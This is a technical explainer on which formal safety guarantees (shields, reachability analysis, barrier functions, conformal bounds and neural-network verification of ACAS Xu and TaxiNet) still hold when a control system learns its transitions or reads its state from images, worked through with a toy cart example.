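# Which safety guarantees survive when an AI system learns its own state space

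## What the classical guarantees promise and what they assume

In control engineering and computer science, a safety guarantee is a proof that a system will never enter the situations its designers consider dangerous, or will enter them no more often than a stated limit. The idea goes back to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, summarize his notion of safety as requiring that "bad" things do not happen, and trace how control theorists arrived at much the same notion for moving machines.

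Such a proof is about a model of the system. The model lists the situations the system can be in, gives a rule for how one leads to the next, and marks some as forbidden. For most of the field's history, a person wrote the whole model. Many AI systems now learn part of it from data, such as how the world responds to their actions, how to interpret camera images, or even which variables to describe the world with. The old proofs are still mathematically valid, but whether they apply to the physical machine depends on which part of the model was learned.

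### States, actions and learned states

A toy example is enough to define the terms. A cart runs along a track of numbered cells and crashes if it reaches or passes cell 6. At each step, its controller changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1, and the cart then moves forward by the new speed. Speeds run from 0 to 3, and a command that would take the speed outside that range leaves it unchanged.

A state describes the system's situation, and the state space is the set of all possible states. The cart's state is its cell and speed, so (4, 2) means cell 4 at speed 2. An action is a choice open to the controller, here one of the three speed changes, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The transition model gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action. States, actions, a transition model and a reward for each step together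 make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent finds a rewarding policy by trial and error. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what comes next.

The safety specification states what must not happen. It can be as simple as "never reach cell 6". It can also concern timing, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", in which case the model needs extra states to count the seconds.

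When a system works from images instead of being given the pair (4, 2), an encoder, usually a neural network, turns each observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. Training, rather than a person, determines what those numbers track. A world model combines an encoder with a learned transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A fiber is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. A sharp still photograph of the cart shows its cell but not its speed, so an encoder that receives one photograph at a time must put (4, 1) and (4, 2) in the same fiber.

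### How a shield decides what to allow

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from two automata. The first represents the specification. It follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the specification. The second, which they call an abstraction, is a coarse finite model of the environment. It must include everything the real environment can do, but it may include more.

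Combining the two gives a game in which, each round, the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the specification ever reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are guaranteed to keep the game in the winning region. It can either give the agent the permitted actions before the agent chooses, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is not permitted.

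Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find the winning region. The procedure starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the agent does, until there are no more to add. The states left outside the set form the winning region.

For the cart this takes two rounds. At (5, 2) even braking gives speed 1 and a move to cell 6, so the state is lost, and the same goes for (4, 3) and (5, 3). The next round adds (3, 3), where braking leads to (5, 2) and anything else crashes at once. There the process stops. A formula gives the same answer: a cart at speed v that brakes at every step covers another v(v − 1)/2 cells, so a state is safe when the cell number plus that distance is at most 5. The permitted speed changes near the wall are these:

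| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Cell 3 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 | −1 | none |
| Cell 4 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 | −1 | none |
| Cell 5 | −1, 0 | −1 | none | none |

At cell 4, holding speed is safe at speed 1 but causes a crash at speed 2. At cell 3 and speed 1, the shield blocks speeding up because it would take the cart to cell 5 at speed 2. The cart would not have crashed yet, but no action from there could prevent it. An action can respect every constraint now and still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

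Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

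Any shield built this way has two proven properties. First, a run can violate the specification only after the environment does something the abstraction excludes, which means the abstraction was wrong. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far would make that action a real risk. Neither proof depends on how the agent learns, so the agent can be any neural network. The shielded agent will never enter an unsafe state if the abstraction covers every real transition, the specification marks the right states, and the shield receives the true label of the current state at each step.

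### Never, with a probability, or on average

It is often impossible to guarantee that a system will never reach an unsafe state. Suppose the cart's brakes fail one time in a hundred, leaving the speed unchanged. Near the wall, no controller can now rule out a crash, but a model checker can compute how likely one is. A model checker is a program that examines every run a finite model allows, and for an MDP it can compute the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. From (4, 2) the cart needs to brake successfully twice in a row, so its lowest achievable crash risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. At (4, 1), holding speed carries a risk of 1% and braking a risk of 0.01%. A shield with a limit of 0.5% would therefore forbid holding speed at (4, 1), an action the absolute shield allowed.

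The number of steps matters, because an event with a small probability at every step becomes almost certain if the run is long enough. It also matters whether the limit on risk applies to the whole run or to each decision separately, because in the second case the run as a whole can exceed the limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield of the second kind, which allows an action whenever the agent could still keep the risk within the limit by being careful afterwards. In their example, one of two actions carries a 10% risk each time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at all four steps, and an agent that takes it each time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

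Tolerating some risk can improve performance. In a simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a delivery drone off course. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings. A shield that allowed no risk made it take a longer route, which lowered its final reward. All such results depend on the absolute shield's assumptions, but they also require the correct probability of each possible outcome, not just a complete list of outcomes.

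A constrained MDP gives a weaker guarantee. It adds a cost function alongside the reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. Könighofer and colleagues class this as a separate family from shielding, since nothing needs to block actions at run time. If a crash costs the cart 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that satisfies the constraint crashes in at most one run in a hundred on average. With graded costs, the same average can include much worse individual runs: a hundred runs that cost 1 each have the same average as one run that costs 100 and 99 that cost nothing. The cost function replaces the unsafe labels, and the guarantee assumes that the expectation is taken over the real system's transitions. A separate theory covers how an algorithm finds a policy that meets the limit.

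Reachability analysis extends the backward computation to robots and aircraft, which move through continuous spaces with no finite list of states to search. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind or a second aircraft, that responds to each control action in the most harmful way its bounds permit. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the disturbance can force a failure despite the best possible control. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, it contains every configuration in which a loss of separation may already be unavoidable. Outside the set, the guarantee is again that failure never occurs, over the chosen time horizon, and the calculation also supplies the control that prevents it. The analyst must know the equations of motion, the bounds on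 the disturbance, the failure set and the current state.

It also takes a lot of computation. The usual method lays a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and five need ten billion. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified car with five variables as its running example. A small camera image has thousands of pixels, so nobody can lay such a grid over raw images. A latent state with far fewer entries looks attractive for that reason.

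A barrier function avoids the search. It is a function of the state that is positive or zero on a chosen set of safe states and negative elsewhere, together with a condition on how fast it may fall. If the controller always meets that condition, the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. Wang and colleagues explain that this replaces a question about all possible trajectories with a check at each point of the state space. For a smoothly moving cart with speed v and maximum braking b, one barrier function is the distance to the wall minus v²/(2b), which is the room left after an emergency stop. This value stays constant under full braking, so a cart that brakes fully from a safe state keeps it from dropping below zero. A safety filter, the control theorist's counterpart of a shield, can then pass on the action closest to the intended one that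 satisfies the condition.

Ames and colleagues state the central theorem for systems with known equations of motion. It also guarantees that the system never leaves the safe set, with no time limit. They add that noise and modelling errors may in practice push the system out, in which case the same controllers steer it back. This recovery is helpful, but it can't undo a collision that happened outside the safe set, such as a cart hitting a wall.

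### Four premises, and what happens without them

All five results depend on the model being right. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". Here "world model" means the formal model behind the shield, not a learned latent one. The results assume that the states are complete, the transitions are known or at least bounded, the unsafe labels are correct, and the system reads its current state correctly. Transferring a guarantee means showing that a property proved of the model also holds for the machine, perhaps with a margin. The transfer can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

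Completeness is the easiest premise to overlook. If the cart's state leaves out speed, the shield receives only the cell number, so at cell 4 it must either always allow "hold speed" or always block it. Allowing it lets a cart that arrives at speed 2 crash, while blocking it stops a cart at speed 1 that was in no danger. More computing power does not help, because the input is 4 in both cases. If the cart may start in any state from which a shield that sees the speed could save it, the only safe rule permits only braking in cells 0 to 5, and a cart at rest never moves again. Remembering the previous cell would solve the problem, but only by restoring the missing variable, since the distance covered in the last step equals the current speed.

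Learning the transitions on top of an incomplete state produces a subtler error. Suppose a log contains 100 occasions on which the cart held its speed at cell 4, 95 of them at speed 1 and 5 at speed 2. A transition model fitted to the cell numbers will give "hold" at cell 4 a 5% chance of an immediate crash. That is the correct average over the log, but it is wrong for every individual cart, because holding was certain to cause a crash at speed 2 and certain not to at speed 1. If fast carts become more common, the true crash frequency rises even though the track and brakes haven't changed. A model checker would use the 5% figure without flagging an error.

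Even when the states are complete, the transitions can be wrong. On a wet track where braking does nothing, a cart at (4, 2) follows the table exactly and still crashes. Labels can be wrong too. If someone parks a trolley in cell 5 and nobody updates the specification, the shield still lets a cart at speed 1 roll into it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system classified the object correctly.

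The last premise is that the shield reads the current state correctly. If the speedometer shows 1 when the speed is 2, the shield looks up the wrong column and allows the crash, even though its table is correct. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) gave noisy state estimates to ordinary reachability filters, which assume exact knowledge of the state. A simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle in the worst possible wind collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs, compared with 100% without a filter. A simulated car that located itself by a distant beacon collided in 61.3%, compared with 93.4% without a filter. The car faced no other disturbance, so every failure came from the estimate.

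They include the uncertainty of the estimate in the state and enlarge the unsafe set when that uncertainty grows. With a wide margin, neither vehicle collided in any of the 2,000 runs. With a narrower one, the quadrotor collided in 1.55% of runs. However, because the readings are imperfect, the guarantee is now probabilistic instead of absolute. At any given moment, the car's true position is outside the obstacle with a probability of at least 98.9%, provided that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution whose spread the estimator computes correctly. Paudel and Borquez do not prove a corresponding bound for a whole run.

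### Calibrating an error bound from data

Gaussian errors of known spread are a strong assumption for a neural network that estimates a cart's speed from video. Conformal calibration assumes much less. It uses the network's errors on data kept out of training to set a threshold that a new error will exceed with at most a chosen probability.

Suppose the engineers hold back 99 clips for which they know the true speed, and want a threshold that the error on a new clip will stay within 95% of the time. They run the network on each clip, sort the 99 errors by size and take the one whose rank is 0.95 × (99 + 1), which is the 95th smallest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general rule and its proof. If the new error and the 99 old ones all come from the same source in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to take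 any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five largest. This argument holds however accurate the network is, although a useless network will have a very large threshold. With fewer than 19 held-out errors, the rule gives no finite threshold at the 95% level.

A shield can use this directly. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the network reads a speed of 1.2. The true speed then lies between 0.8 and 1.6, so it must be 1, and the shield can let the cart hold its speed at cell 4. With a threshold of 0.9, the true speed could be 1 or 2, so the shield can allow only braking, which is safe at both speeds.

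The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds for independent draws from one fixed source but may fail when a controller is operating. For example, if the engineers recorded the 99 clips while a person drove, and the shield then brakes earlier than that person did, the camera records different scenes and the proof no longer applies to the threshold.

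Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a population split 90/10 into two groups. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one has 90% coverage, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee. For the cart, the smaller group might be all the clips filmed facing a low sun.

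The 95% figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 errors to another, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points around 95%, according to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates. They suggest roughly 1,000 calibration points for most purposes.

The figure also applies only to a single reading. If each of the 20 readings in a run has a 5% chance of error, every run could still contain one bad reading. Engineers can instead calibrate on the largest error in each of 99 complete runs. The guarantee then covers the whole run, but the threshold is usually wider.

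Five questions apply to any system that learns part of its own model. Did a person choose the states, or did an encoder? Do the transitions come from known physics, from a bound on what can happen, or from a fit to data? Who labeled the unsafe states, and are the labels in physical terms or in the latent space? How does the running system determine its state, and what limits the error? Is the resulting promise "never", "with at most this probability" (per step or per run), or "on average"? For the cart with its full table, a person supplied the states, transitions and labels, the speedometer is perfect, and the promise is "never".

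## Shields when the states are given and the transitions are learned

Suppose the engineers keep the cart's cells, speeds and crash label but no longer know exactly how it responds to its controls. An absolute safety guarantee can still hold in some such cases. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) keeps the guarantee because a person supplies a list of every state that each action can lead to, together with a controller that avoids the unsafe ones. The agent also learns a model, but uses it only to find the most rewarding safe action. If the learned model is wrong, the robot may take a longer route, but it still won't hit anything.

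If the brakes sometimes fail, the engineers have to estimate from data how likely a failure is, because a list of possible outcomes is not enough.

### From counts to intervals

The engineers estimate the failure rate by braking 100 times from cell 4 at speed 2. They count one failure, so their estimate is 1%. But if the true rate is 1%, a run of 100 trials has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and a shield built from such a run would treat the brakes as perfect.

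*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each transition a Clopper-Pearson interval of probabilities instead of a single number. At the 95% level, the interval's upper end is the failure rate at which a count at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of experiments produce an interval containing it. Computer scientists call such an estimate probably approximately correct, or PAC.

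A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of possible probabilities for each transition. Safety calculations on it use whichever probabilities in the set make failure most likely. From (4, 2), the cart has to brake successfully there and again at (5, 1). If the engineers get the same counts in both states, and the upper end of the interval is u, the worst-case crash risk is 1 − (1 − u)²:

| Braking trials in each state | Failures in each state | 95% interval for the failure rate | Worst-case crash risk from (4, 2) |
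|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.48% to 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.81% to 1.2% | 2.4% |

If the brakes fail exactly 1% of the time, the true risk is 2.0%, and the calculation from 100 trials overstates it fivefold. Ten times as much data makes the interval a quarter to a third as wide.

A full model has many transitions, and the guarantee depends on all their intervals being right at once. With 100 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval has to hold with 99.95% confidence. For one failure in 100 trials, this higher confidence raises the upper end of the interval from 5.4% to about 10%.

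Counts also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If the engineers do not know in advance which transitions are possible, they have to assume a minimum probability for any transition that exists, and they cannot get that minimum from the data. If they assume 1%, 368 braking trials without a failure are enough to rule out brake failure at the 95% level. If they assume 0.1%, they need about 3,700.

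### What the robust shield guarantees

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give each run a risk budget, say 5%. At every step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no higher than the current budget. A crash state must get a budget of 100%, and every other state must get at least the lowest worst-case risk achievable from it.

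With 1,000 trials, braking at (4, 2) carries up to a 1.8% risk of an immediate crash. That leaves up to 3.2% of the 5% limit for (5, 1), which is enough to cover the last braking step. With 100 trials, the worst-case risk from (4, 2) is at least 10.6%, so the engineers cannot build the shield unless they collect more data or accept a higher limit.

The budget cannot grow on average, so the limit applies to the whole run, unlike the limit of a shield that checks each decision separately.

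Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit for all probabilities inside the intervals. They also prove that for every policy that is safe in this sense, the shield accepts one that earns nearly as much reward, or just as much if the lowest worst-case risks are exact. The second result needs an extra condition, which holds automatically if the shield has access to the full state.

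The guarantee transfers to the unknown MDP whenever the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the chance of a violation in any run is at most 5%. The 95% applies once, to the collection of the data, so if the data were misleading, no run that uses the shield has the guarantee.

The team tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Every robust shield the team could build from the data met the required safety level. On a slippery version of Pacman, small samples were not enough to build one. Shields built from single estimates earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. The proof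 is stronger evidence of safety than these tests, because each safety figure comes from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to measure a small violation rate precisely.

All the samples came from a simulator, which could run every action in every state as often as needed. The "unknown" system that the shield protected was therefore the simulator. To get the same guarantee for a physical cart, someone would have to drive it toward the wall thousands of times or show that the simulator's transition probabilities match the cart's.

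### Why a probabilistic shield has to choose

Some difficulties remain even when the probabilities are known exactly. An absolute shield can enforce its specification without ever interfering with a safe policy, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small MDP in which no shield can do both.

The example amounts to a coin toss. After either result, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that leads to certain failure. A policy is safe if its probability of failure is at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action after only one of the two results is therefore safe, while one that takes it after both always fails. The shield observes only one result in each run. If it permits the dangerous action after both results, it allows the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the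 action after either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

The robust shield avoids this problem because the agent must commit before the toss. To take the risk after heads, the agent assigns a budget of 100% to heads and 0% to tails. The agent has more to learn under this shield, since it must choose budgets as well as actions.

Without such a commitment, designers have to choose between permissiveness and a guaranteed risk limit. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield that permits every safe policy but can let the risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that an absolute shield would. A common older design blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available, but this does not guarantee a limit on risk over the whole run. In one drone-delivery simulation with a 20% limit,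 a shield of this type left the crash probability at 24.0%, the same as without a shield.

Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs of past behavior. They add permitted choices one at a time and check after each addition that the worst case is still within the limit. In the drone simulation, this shield permitted 65.6% of the agent's choices, compared with 20.7% for an absolute shield, and kept the crash probability at 20.0%. The shield can keep growing while the system is in use, but only between runs. If it changes during a run, the risk can exceed the limit even though every version of the shield would have been safe by itself.

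### Continuous states and a backup controller

Counting requires a finite list of states. A cart whose position and speed vary continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state, so no state accumulates 1,000 trials. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) fits the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that relies on similar states behaving similarly. It gives every prediction an error bar, which is narrow near the data and wide far from it.

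Their shield also needs a backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running. For the cart, the backup might stop it near cell 2 and hold it there. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the state after that action and after each of a fixed number of steps under the backup. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of likely states. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over. The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup can very probably bring it back.

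The theorem adds up the risk of each step. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, the shield allowed a 0.01% risk per step over 1,000 steps, so the run should be safe with a probability of at least 90%. For this to follow, several things must be true:

- The backup controller really does keep the system in the invariant set, and every run starts there.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the outcome by at most a proportional amount.
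- With high probability, the Gaussian process's error bars are wide enough to cover the true dynamics.
- The predicted states are close enough to a Gaussian distribution that skew and heavy tails do not matter.
- Disturbances stay within known bounds, and sensor noise is Gaussian with a known spread.

To meet the backup requirement, someone has to know enough about the dynamics to establish the invariant set, so the dynamics are not wholly unknown. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics.

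The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful. They tested it by drawing 5,000 sample predictions at each step, and in one obstacle-avoidance task the samples failed the normality test at 13 of 21 steps. They consider the departures mostly negligible, and a test with so many samples can detect small ones. But the shield's guarantee concerns rare events, for which even small departures can matter a lot. The ellipsoids are also too small for the stated bound. The method sets their size using the one-dimensional normal distribution, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid at the nominal 99.99% level contains only about 99.2% of the probability.

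The measured results were better than these doubts suggest. At the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli recorded no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. Some violations occurred early in training, before the error bars had become reliable. The shielded agents also sometimes earned low rewards. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, the shielded agent earned an average reward of 30.7, while an agent trained with a constrained-MDP method earned 152 but was unsafe 2% of the time. In another task, a hopping robot stayed upright throughout, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

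### Rules about history and a learned backup

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) also extend recovery-based shielding to rules about sequences of events, in *RECREG*. In one of their examples, from the video game Seaquest, a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states can track this rule. *RECREG* adds the automaton's state to the environment's state, so that breaking the rule means reaching an unsafe state.

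RECREG learns its backup policy rather than having a person supply one. It trains the backup only to minimize the chance of ever breaking the rule, while a separate policy pursues the reward. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is below that step's allowance. The backup must be safe enough from the starting states, though not necessarily the safest possible, and the shield must calculate the risk correctly.

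Most of the theory assumes a finite set of states and covers three cases. If the engineers know the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first training step. If the system estimates them from counts, the guarantee holds with high probability after enough visits to every state-action pair. If it learns the risk without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged. The proofs also assume that danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, as it does when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

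"Enough visits" can mean a very large number. The bound is proportional to (H/ε)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ), where H is the horizon, ε the tolerated error, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that a check is wrong. For the cart, with 24 states short of the wall, three actions, a horizon of 10, an error of 1% and δ at 5%, the bound is about 175 million visits per pair, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the bound. The bound allows for actions that can lead to any state, so a cart whose brakes either work or fail should need far fewer visits.

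In experiments on small simulated tasks, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases, missing it mainly in larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared it with an earlier budget shield, giving both the true probabilities. In a grid world that required 99% safety, RECREG earned 26.3 and the budget shield 19.0. Budget shields are proven optimal, but the proof concerns which policies the shield permits, and the agent still has to find a good one among a much larger set of choices. A version of RECREG for video games replaces the table with a learned latent world model, and its guarantee requires that model to be accurate.

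### The states must still be complete

These methods relax the premise about transitions, one of the four behind the classical guarantees. Engineers no longer need to know the dynamics, but they need data on every relevant action, including the dangerous ones, and the shield blocks more actions when the data are thin. The shield now limits the risk of reaching an unsafe state rather than ruling it out, and that limit holds only with a certain confidence. The other three premises are almost unchanged. A person still lists the states and labels the unsafe ones, and the shield still has to read the current state. The finite methods need an exact reading, while the Gaussian process method tolerates some noise.

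This arguably leaves the hardest part to people. On a public road, nobody has a list of everything that affects safety, let alone sensors that report all of it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues partly address this with a shield that needs only a finite summary of the state, even if the full state space is infinite. All the situations that the summary groups together must behave alike as far as safety is concerned, so it can leave out the cart's color but must include its speed.

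Confidence intervals do not reveal a missing variable. In the earlier log that recorded only the cart's cell, holding speed at cell 4 led to an immediate crash 5 times in 100, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. With 500 crashes in 10,000 tries, the interval narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. The extra data makes the engineers more confident in the estimate, but it is still wrong for every individual cart.

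## Verifying and shielding controllers that read their state from images

The shields for learned transitions still need the current state, which the cart's sensors supply directly. Many machines instead estimate their state from camera images, usually with a neural network. To prove anything about such a machine, engineers must know how the network behaves on every input it might receive. Two aviation systems, one that takes a few physical quantities as input and one that takes pictures of a taxiway, show how much the kind of input matters.

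### Proving statements about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified avionics hardware. Its developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together fit in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the aircraft's own speed. The network scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

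Simulated encounters can reveal bad advice but cannot rule it out for untested inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that can prove a statement for every input in a region. One such region covers head-on encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly toward the aircraft. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The solver proved that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score in this region for any of the 42 networks checked, taking just under eight hours in total.

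To prove a statement, Reluplex searches the region for a counterexample. This is hard because of the network's 300 hidden units, called ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive ("on"), or outputs zero otherwise ("off"). If every unit were fixed as on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm could quickly decide whether a counterexample exists. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

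A small network shows why a solver can skip most of them. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. Suppose the solver has to check whether the output can exceed 1. It splits on the first unit, considering the on and off cases separately. If the first unit is on, x is positive, so the second unit must be off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The output therefore cannot exceed 1, and the solver needed only one split to handle both units.

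To delay splitting, Reluplex starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units and repairs them one by one. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often proves that a unit must be on or must be off. Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

The solver proved a statement about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four. In another check, it found an input for which a network disagreed with the original table, an error the developers planned to fix by retraining. The general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The solver monitors the error from its rounded arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee a correct answer.

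The proof rules out an absurd piece of advice from the network, but it does not show that the aircraft avoids a collision. In the head-on region, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. The strongest turn available is 3 degrees per second, which has little effect in that time. Showing that the aircraft avoids a collision would take a further proof about how both aircraft move, starting from much farther apart, and the five inputs would have to be accurate.

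### Small pixel changes

The ACAS Xu region could be described with a lower and an upper limit for each of five inputs. There is no such simple description of the input images for TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle it is pointing, and a controller steers using those two estimates.

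The safety specification is still easy to write, because it concerns the aircraft's position and angle. Specifying which images the camera might produce at each position is hard. Limiting the value of each pixel does not help, because even an 8-by-16-pixel image in only black and white has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, almost all of which look like static. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established way to mathematically model the real images a system might encounter.

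One substitute is to prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a single image stays the same, or nearly the same, when every pixel changes by at most a small amount δ. *Reluplex* reports such checks on an ACAS Xu network, which takes sensor values instead of pixels. For one test input, the solver found an input change that altered the network's advice at δ = 0.05 and proved that none existed at δ = 0.025.

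For a camera, such a proof covers slight sensor noise around the tested images. It does not cover a new position on the taxiway, or a shadow or skid mark, which can change many pixels by a large amount. It also does not show that the network's original answer was right. A network that gets the aircraft's position wrong in one image may get it just as wrong in every nearby image, and so pass the test.

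### Images from a generative model

A more ambitious substitute is to train a second network to produce the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for a simulated Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 meters per second. They collected 10,000 flight simulator images from one 200-meter stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 by 16 gray pixels. They then trained a generator to produce a plausible image from the aircraft's position, its angle, and two extra numbers that represent everything else that varies, such as whether a centerline dash is in view.

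The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two networks can be joined into one. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and each has known limits. Existing tools can verify a network like that.

The team divided all positions and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could output for any image the generator could produce there. The team then used these bounds and the aircraft's equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next. The last step was the usual backward search from the cells off the runway.

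They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its initial angle is reasonably small. If the angle is under 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the center within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outward.

These results hold for generated images. To check how well those represent the simulator's images, the team measured the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. They did not expect exact matches, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover any image from the simulator, let alone from a real camera. To close that gap, they would have to show that the controller steers almost identically for a real image and its nearest generated one. They suggest adding pixel noise to the verification in future work, which would be a step toward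 this. The team also excluded the outer part of the range of the two extra numbers because the generator often made flawed images there. This was sensible, but it made the choice of images covered by the theorem partly a matter of judgment.

A verifier that rounds the reachable positions up to whole cells after every step accumulates error, and may be unable to prove that a safe system is safe. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this error by analyzing several steps together as one large network. In one taxiing test with coarse cells, the older method and a one-step version both failed to prove safety at 3 seconds, while a two-step version succeeded. The experiments also included a transformer, a more modern type of network, with 32-by-32-pixel color images.

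These images are still small. TaxiNet takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a newer solver framework for convolutional networks, the type most often used to process images, but it still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the approach has potential for real-world networks. Better solvers also leave the main obstacle in place, which is that someone has to define the set of images. The TaxiNet studies of 2025 and 2026 measure how often the network is wrong and reason about the consequences, without trying to verify it over images.

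### A table of perception errors

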